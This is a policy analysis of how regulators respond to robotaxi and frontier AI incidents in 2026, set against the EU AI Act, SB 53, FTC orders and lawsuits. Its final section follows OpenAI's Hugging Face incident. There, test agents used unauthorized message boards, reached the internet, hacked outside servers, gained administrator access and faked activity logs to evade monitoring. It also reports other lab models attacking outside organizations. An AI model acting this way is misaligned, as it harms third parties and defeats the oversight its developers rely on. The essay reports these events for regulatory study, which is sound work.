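OpenAI received a request for information after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic received one after its model attacked three outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to providers of the most advanced models asked about security, including whether companies run their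 models in environments the models can't escape.

By early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations might open in December or January. In these two cases, the Commission has so far used its power to request information but not its power to order a model changed or withdrawn. The enforcement system is only four months old, so this is little evidence of whether the Commission would be willing to order a withdrawal.

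Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, which is the main question in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer matters beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

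The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits poorly when an agent escapes and hacks a real company, even though the hack affects the real world.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, withdrawal wouldn't help much against a model that is still in testing, because a company can't take a model off the market if it has never released it. The Commission would want to order the company to stop the test or run it without internet access. The mitigation power might allow such an order after an evaluation, but restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market. California's permits cover robotaxi testing as well as commercial service, so the DMV could stop Pony.ai's test cars.

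### What the American state laws allow

SB 53 gives California much less power than Article 93 gives the Commission. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The remedy is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Goodwin. SB 53 provides for injunctions only in lawsuits by employees whose company has retaliated against them for whistleblowing, so a judge could not use it to stop a dangerous model.

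New York's RAISE Act also relies on lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, so the law's lack of a power to stop a model was probably deliberate.

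According to LaRoche, Illinois's SB 315 has the same basic structure. Its annual audit might find that a company is ignoring its own framework, but the auditor can't order the company to stop. None of the three laws requires a permit, and none appears to let an official suspend a model without going to court.

### Asking a judge

California's suit against OpenAI relies on general state laws that allow injunctions. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction before trial if the state shows that it will probably win. If the law in question specifically provides for injunctions, courts then presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this. The state supreme court set that rule in 1983 in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*.

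An injunction can still take a long time to have any effect. In May 2020 California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for classifying their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August. An appeals court put it on hold, then upheld it in October. In November voters approved a ballot measure that exempted the companies, so the injunction never changed how they operated.

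A case about a frontier model could be slower, because the judge would have to understand what the model did and write an order that the company could follow and the state could check. An order not to test hacking agents on computers with internet access would be much easier to enforce than an order to "make the model safe", which would be too vague.

The delay has two benefits. The company can contest the evidence before someone who doesn't work for the agency seeking the restriction, which Waymo couldn't do before the DMV barred it from freeways. And a company that violates an injunction is in contempt of court, which is more serious than missing a regulator's deadline.

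### FTC orders to delete models

The FTC can also go to court, but it often settles. It drafts a complaint and negotiates a consent order, which the public can usually comment on for 30 days before it becomes final. The company doesn't have to admit wrongdoing, but the order typically lasts 20 years, and violating it can bring civil penalties.

Several FTC orders have required companies to destroy algorithms or models:

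- In 2019 the agency ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the algorithms it had derived from that data. This was an order against a bankrupt company that hadn't responded to the complaint, so it wasn't a settlement.
- In 2021 Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos.
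- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and to delete images and algorithms. Its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained by breaking the law. It makes sense when the company got its data illegally. The Rite Aid order is a better precedent for a dangerous model, since the FTC objected to what the system did to people in the stores.

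None of these orders involved a frontier model. Deleting a frontier model would destroy an enormous investment and could disrupt thousands of businesses that had built products on it. It also wouldn't address the cause of an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI could delete the experimental models and train new ones that behaved the same way. Conditions on how the company tests its models would be more useful, and a consent order can include them if the company agrees.

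Consent orders can also come too late to protect anyone from the product they cover. Everalbum had already closed its app when the FTC announced the settlement.

### How Italy stopped ChatGPT

Privacy regulators in Europe can move much faster. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also said that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, didn't tell people enough about it and didn't check users' ages.

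The Garante's order was about data processing, but ChatGPT can't respond to users without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. On April 11 the Garante listed the conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after it was blocked.

OpenAI published more information about how it used personal data and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. It also began asking Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. It offered to delete false statements about people, saying that correcting them was technically impossible at the time.

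These were real changes, but they mostly concerned the service around the model. The Garante didn't make OpenAI retrain a model, and it had no general power to decide whether ChatGPT was safe. Privacy law would give a regulator very little basis for acting against a model that leaked nobody's data but gave excellent instructions for making a weapon.

How well the Garante's method works also depends on the company. In January 2025 it issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had told the regulator it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so people in Italy could run copies that the order didn't reach.

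### The national blocks on Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia went further in January 2026 by blocking access to the chatbot Grok themselves. Users of X had been using Grok to edit photos so that real people, some of them apparently children, appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed later that week.

None of them needed an AI law. Indonesia's rules for online services let its communications ministry block prohibited content, including pornography. Malaysia's regulator acted under the country's communications law, after deciding that the company's replies to earlier notices relied too much on users reporting abuse. This power is quite different from the Commission's because internet providers could carry out the blocks without xAI's help. However, people can often get around a block with a virtual private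 network.

xAI had limited some image generation to paying subscribers on January 9, which didn't satisfy many critics. About five days later X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later in January, and Indonesia did so on February 1 with continued monitoring.

The blocks probably added to the pressure on the company, but they were not the only cause of this. British regulators and California had each opened an investigation, and the company was getting widespread bad publicity. The blocks were the only response that limited people's access while the company worked on a fix.

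The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X that month under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers then used the Omnibus to ban, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. EU regulators would then have a rule that directly covers another incident like Grok's.

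Intervention worked in these cases partly because anyone could see the harm in the images, and partly because xAI could restrict the feature without withdrawing the whole model. A block would do far less about an agent that escapes from a test in California and attacks computers in Malaysia, because the agent isn't a service that Malaysians visit.

### A request to pause research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

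OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with a joint statement that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. These steps partly meet what the NSA reportedly wanted. The companies may have agreed to more in private, but the public evidence suggests they chose which parts to accept.

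The NSA doesn't license AI research, so the companies had no permit to lose if they refused its request. Waymo, by contrast, could lose the permits that its whole California service depends on if it disobeys the DMV's freeway order. Even the DMV's informal request to Cruise in 2023 carried the threat of suspension. The NSA's request is also vaguer than a permit condition. There is no public definition of the cryptography research it covers, no date or test for ending the pause, and no way for outsiders to check compliance.

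An informal request can still put considerable pressure on frontier developers, who want government contracts and favorable policies and have good reasons not to appear careless about national security. Such a request is also quick and can remain secret, which may be sensible when it concerns an unpatched weakness in encryption. It can also cover research inside a company, which the EU's powers over the market barely reach.

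The NSA has relied on voluntary cooperation from researchers before. In 1981 a study group of academics and government representatives recommended that cryptographers let the agency review their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the cryptographers were free to publish anyway. Similarly, if OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to pause, the NSA cannot force them to unless another part of the government has a legal power that covers the work, such as export controls.

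## Investigations, fines and lawsuits

An authority that can't stop a company from operating may still be able to impose a financial penalty on it. Cruise is the clearest example among robotaxi operators. Three authorities penalized it after the crash of October 2023, all because of what the company had told officials or left out.

### Three penalties for one crash

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered Cruise to appear at a hearing in February 2024 and show why it shouldn't be fined. The commission accused the company of giving it incomplete information about the crash and of making misleading public comments about their dealings with each other. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. In a second ruling, the CPUC asked how the company had arrived at that sum and why it shouldn't pay more, such as $112,500, which is $7,500 a day for 15 days. A CPUC judge found that from October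 3 to October 18 Cruise had failed to give a full account of the crash, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.

Cruise raised its offer to $112,500 and had settled with the CPUC by June 2024. It also agreed to send the commission reports on its collisions in California, according to Claims Journal (2024). The fine, which news stories called the maximum, was the maximum only at the $7,500 daily rate. The commission's ruling had mentioned other sections of the state code that might support a different amount, and Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

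NHTSA's penalty was larger and came with supervision. Its *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, required Cruise to pay $1.5 million because two of its crash reports omitted that the car had dragged the woman. On October 3, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the dragging, then filed its first report later that day. But neither that report nor the follow-up on October 11 described the car's second movement, although the form calls for "post-crash details". Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3.

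The gap in the written reports mattered even though NHTSA already had the video, because the agency sorts and publishes written reports, and its staff can't watch every video to check whether the company's description left out the worst part. The order doesn't explain how the agency set the $1.5 million penalty. At today's maximum of $27,874 per violation per day, the penalty for leaving one report uncorrected for 31 days and the other for 23 would be almost exactly that amount, but this may be a coincidence, since the maximum was slightly lower then.

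For two years, with an optional third, Cruise also had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on:

- how many cars it had operated in each zip code, how far they had driven and in what mode;
- important updates to its driving software;
- its cars' known traffic violations, including those for which nobody had issued a citation;
- the benchmarks it used to decide whether to maintain, expand or shrink its service.

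NHTSA could shorten the interval to 60 days. Cruise had to meet the agency every quarter, with General Motors present, and write a plan for improving its crash reports. If Cruise broke the agreement, NHTSA could go directly to federal court. These terms were arguably more useful to the agency than the money, because its general crash order doesn't require companies to report mileage or traffic violations. But the terms were barely tested, because the first report on operations was due in late November 2024 and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December.

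The Justice Department treated the same omission as a crime. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing. That afternoon the company filed its incomplete report.

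In November 2024 Cruise accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it as long as the company meets the agreement's terms. Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. For three years it had to cooperate with the government, run a safety compliance program and report on it annually. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of an internal investigation, sharing some legally privileged documents and making sure the employees responsible no longer worked there.

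| Authority | Payment | Conduct it punished | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding details for 15 days; misleading public comments | Collision reports |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that left out the dragging | Two years, with an optional third |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record meant to influence an investigation | Three years |

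### Why the fines were about reporting

The three payments total about $2.1 million, and none was a penalty for the collision itself. One reason is that Cruise was only partly to blame, since a human driver had thrown the woman into the car's path. Another is that the authorities had clear rules about reports but hardly any about how driving software should behave after hitting someone. NHTSA had no performance standard for that, and in 2023 California's police couldn't issue a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car. It was much easier to prove that a mandatory report left something out than that a software design choice was unreasonable.

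So the fines show that the omission was the conduct the law made easiest to punish, not that officials thought it was worse than the injury. The collision itself cost Cruise more, but through private law. According to SFist, the company paid the woman $8 million, nearly four times the total fines.

Losing its permit cost Cruise far more than the fines did. General Motors recorded nearly $500 million in restructuring charges for Cruise in the last quarter of 2023, more than 200 times what the three authorities collected. Fortune reported that Cruise also lost much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff. The DMV's order did not cause all of this. Cruise chose to stop driverless service in other states, and the charges included the cost of delaying a new vehicle. General Motors had spent over $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and might eventually have stopped funding it even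 without a crash. But even if the suspension accounts for only a tenth of the charges, it cost over 20 times as much as the fines.

### What the AI laws allow

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can bring a case (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law). People harmed by a violation cannot sue under SB 53 (National Law Review).

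The section's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although all frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and hides an incident would be breaking the law without risking this fine.

An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments to the state's bill that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times what the amended law allows. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on the state's attorney general to enforce it.

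The EU's AI Act has a much higher limit on fines because the limit rises with the company's revenue. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can impose the fine itself, but it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The same limit applies to a company that answers a formal request from the Commission with incomplete or misleading information. A developer that withheld information from the Commission, as Cruise did from NHTSA, could therefore be fined up to 3% of its revenue even if the Commission never proved anything else. California's law is weaker. SB 53 penalizes a failure to report an incident "as required", but the required report can be a short statement. A developer that left out the most embarrassing part might argue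 that it had complied, or that a misleading statement was an honest mistake.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals a little under eight minutes of revenue.

Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, so the EU's 3% limit would be about $2 billion. California would have to prove around 2,000 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to reach the same amount.

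The $2 billion figure is too high for a fine imposed in 2026, because the EU uses revenue from the previous financial year and Anthropic has grown extremely fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had been like that one, the limit would be about $170 million. That is still a serious penalty, but it's less than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the 2026 rate.

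Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so a $2 billion fine would hurt more than it appears to as a percentage of revenue. A $1 million fine would still be trivial. If a developer of Anthropic's size could make a test environment more secure by delaying a release for one day, and the release would add 1% to its revenue, the delay would cost about $1.8 million. A company that thought only about the $1 million fine would skip the delay even if it were certain to be caught.

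Car regulators have not solved this problem. The $2.1 million that Cruise paid equals between six and seven minutes of revenue at its parent company, General Motors, which took in about $172 billion in 2023. NHTSA can fine a company up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation, but its fine for Cruise was far below that maximum. The authorities had much more leverage over Cruise than California has over Anthropic, but very little of it came from the fines they collected.

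### The federal investigation

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena runs to 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies, which it did not name, had received such demands too, and that more organizations would receive demands later.

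*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI as promising to "engage constructively" with the FTC. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce its demand, which takes time but usually works if the demand is reasonable.

The government could learn much more from this investigation than from any incident report, because the FTC can compare a company's internal documents with its marketing and question the people who approved both. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for violating an order the FTC has already obtained.

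A frontier developer that gave the FTC a false answer in its investigation could face the same sort of charge as Cruise. It is a federal crime to falsify a record to obstruct a matter before any federal agency, and this applies to AI companies even though there is no federal law on reporting AI incidents. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has given the FTC a false answer.

The FTC's legal theory also limits what it can pursue. The agency can readily allege deception if a company advertised safeguards that it didn't have. The case is harder if the company was honest about a dangerous experiment and went ahead with it anyway, because the agency would then have to argue that the experiment was unfair to consumers, who may have had no dealings with the company.

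### California's case

California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026. At the end of September, it announced a subpoena of OpenAI and said it was monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). That same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). So far Bonta has sued only OpenAI over incidents of this kind.

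Candor matters in this case, as it did in Cruise's. The California Attorney General says in the complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. The state also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

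OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It told Boone that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged with Bonta's office. The comparison with Cruise is limited because Cruise admitted its omission, whereas the claim against OpenAI is still an allegation. The biggest difference is in how the state could respond to missing information. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, but the attorney general could only add the alleged stonewalling to a lawsuit and ask a judge to act.

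The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, and there is no public sign that the state has brought a penalty case under that law. The state had said that OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion, which makes this less surprising. California might still use SB 53 indirectly, because the suit relies on the unfair competition law, which allows a case based on a breach of another statute.

The older law could also be more expensive for OpenAI. It allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million. Deception would be hard to prove, but if Bonta could show that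 OpenAI made deceptive safety claims to a large number of Californians, the penalty might exceed anything likely under SB 53.

OpenAI faces other government lawsuits over ordinary use of ChatGPT. Boone reported that at least eight states had sued before California did, alleging that the chatbot harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Consumer protection law fits these cases better than it fits a case about an escaped test agent, because they concern a product that millions of people use.

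### When private people sue

Families have sued chatbot companies for wrongful death since at least 2024. That year, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case continue. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families but did not publish the terms.

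Both Character.AI and OpenAI also changed their products after being sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued it. Bad publicity and pressure from lawmakers probably contributed, so it's hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused by themselves. But they had some effect before any court had decided who was liable and before SB 53 took effect.

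A crash claim is usually simpler than a chatbot claim, because the car's sensors recorded what happened and the court can judge it by traffic law. In a chatbot case, the family has to connect months of conversation to a decision the user made, often while already ill. The company can argue that the death had other causes, that the user ignored warnings, or that the output was speech. Even an excellent record of the conversation doesn't establish what would have happened without it.

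Crash victims also have a better chance of being paid than people harmed by frontier AI. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, but it has no similar requirement for frontier developers. This difference could matter a lot in a lawsuit against a small company, though it matters little in one against Google.

Compensating one family does not protect other users' conversations. In November 2026, Character.AI was planning to auction its platform and the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bonta and 41 other attorneys general opposed the sale because it had no safeguards for those users, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

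Private groups are also trying to change how frontier developers operate. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opened a suit by Public Citizen and three other organizations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The suit concerns agents that escaped their developers' control, and it seeks an injunction but no money. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The groups may be able to meet this requirement, because the state supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can do so by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. If they succeed, their suit could reach more companies than the state's has.

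### Whether fines understate the pressure

A defender of the current AI laws could reply that eight minutes of revenue is the wrong measure. Investigations take up executives' time, run up large legal fees, and can turn up documents that other plaintiffs will use. A company selling shares must also disclose them to investors. Anthropic warned in its filing that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed, Curi reported. The demand for its executives' testimony went out the same day the company was pitching one of the largest stock listings in history. Business customers might also leave a developer whose agents break into other people's computers.

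This reply is right that a company could care far more about an investigation than about the maximum fine. If bad news reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $5 billion, more than twice the $2 billion EU fine in the example above. Cruise's experience also supports this, since fines were a very small part of what the crash cost it.

But most of Cruise's losses came after an authority had stopped its service and set conditions for restarting it, whereas the pressure on Anthropic depends on what investors and customers think. They may care more about whether an incident will delay revenue than about whether it endangered strangers, and they may forgive a company whose models are better than its competitors'. A stock listing also happens only once, so an investigation that is frightening in that month could be a routine paragraph in the annual report two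 years later.

Indirect pressure can also give a company a financial reason to interpret its reporting duties narrowly, if disclosing an incident leads to subpoenas, lawsuits and a lower share price while the penalty for not reporting it is at most $1 million. Cruise's penalties countered that incentive directly because they were for omitting information. To do the same, SB 53 would need a higher maximum penalty and a broader definition of what companies have to report.

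There is little evidence so far that customers will punish a developer. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The third quarter ended before the FTC confirmed its subpoenas and before the reports about Anthropic's agent and the Philadelphia police, so the fourth quarter will be a better test.

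## A frontier model incident followed through the law: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly fined OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face or ordered it to change how it tests models. The company made many changes anyway. It also decided for itself when to resume testing, a decision it had already misjudged once, just before the break-in.

### From May to July

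In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI's main account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first known sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. More agents began using the server as an improvised message board. By May 26 an agent had also used it to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed for that work.

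An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know how significant it was. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic took the server down. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By July 8, the day it recorded the rebuild as finished, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

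The tests measured how well models could break into software, so OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. Most already had the correct answer, but they misjudged how OpenAI would grade it and kept searching, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

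The hacking took place between July 9 and 13 and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to a Hugging Face analysis covered in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that METR's investigation counted 1,200 agents. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

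Nobody was physically hurt. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models or datasets. But the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Agents also used four accounts on four other online services, one of them to relay traffic and another to store data.

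### Who found out, and who told whom

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16 and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. When it tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a model with published weights instead.

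OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, six days after the hacking at Hugging Face ended. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The company began stopping the test runs that day. It did not realize that its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI dates that discovery to July 20 and announced its role on July 21.

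In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with Hugging Face and had informed the maker of the flawed package software. A week later it added that it was notifying the owners of other affected services. The statement mentions no report to a regulator.

The announcement came quickly, two days after the alert, but Hugging Face had already told the police and the public, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping its part secret for long. The case is therefore weak evidence that a developer would voluntarily disclose an incident with no outside victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

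### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the hacking. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. By August 26 some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in this sort of training or in a test. A severe alert pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also further isolated its test computers from the internet and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart.

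OpenAI had used such monitoring before the incident, but not on these tests. The company says the version running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Still, it suggests that a fairly ordinary precaution might have prevented most of the harm.

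The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an independent report on the agents' behavior. But OpenAI chose to give these organizations access, and no authority set the terms.

### The intrusion against SB 53's definition

Pho reported that California considered the event below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident, which CounselStack reproduces, has four categories, and the event clearly falls outside three of them.

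*Access to model weights.* The agents reached sensitive parts of OpenAI's network, but neither company has said that the agents took or altered any weights. Even if they did, this category also requires a death or bodily injury.

*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The agents' conduct was of a type the law covers, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The law's definition of "property" includes intangible property, so stolen data might count. But nothing public suggests losses near the law's $1 billion threshold.

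*Loss of control* is the most natural description of what happened, but the category also requires a death or bodily injury, so the intrusion falls outside it.

*Deception of the developer.* The incident comes much closer to fitting this category, which doesn't require anyone to get hurt. It requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR found that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log seems like a clear case of deceiving whoever reads it.

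The state could reply that the law excludes this behavior because it occurred in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. That argument is only partly convincing, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to test whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and the unauthorized messages had started during training two months earlier.

The last requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. But it also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The state could argue that the behavior of a research model without those protections is weak evidence of the risk from products.

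The fourth category arguably covered the intrusion, but its wording is vague enough that a company could decide in good faith not to report it. OpenAI probably wouldn't have faced a penalty for not reporting.

The threshold decision also doesn't settle whether OpenAI complied with the rest of SB 53. A large developer's safety framework has to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that the models circumvent oversight. If OpenAI didn't follow its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the company had nothing to report.

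### Wiener's criticism and the case for a high threshold

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required developers, before training a model, to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down. The attorney general could have sought court orders, as well as penalties if a model caused theft or an imminent risk to public safety. Wiener is probably right, though the state would still have needed to go to court.

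Lawmakers had also considered a broader version of SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, lists changes made to satisfy opponents, including one that limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying. If the third category had covered any loss of control of a frontier model, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion.

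The section of California law that protects whistleblowers defines the same term more broadly. As FindLaw reproduces it, the definition includes unauthorized access to model weights that causes property damage or loss, which shows that lawmakers weren't thinking only of physical injury. It wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident either, since the agents aren't known to have accessed weights.

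Reasonable arguments support a narrow threshold. Business groups told the committee that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that criminals or foreign governments might steal sensitive information from the state. A full report in July could have described software flaws that the vendor hadn't fixed. The governor had just vetoed a broad law and was more likely to sign a narrow one. And the public learned about this incident without a mandatory report.

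These arguments only weakly justify leaving out an incident this serious. An SB 53 report is short and confidential, so OpenAI could have omitted the technical details and added facts later. The concern about flooding the state with trivial reports also doesn't apply well to a break-in by hundreds of agents that lasted several days and affected other companies.

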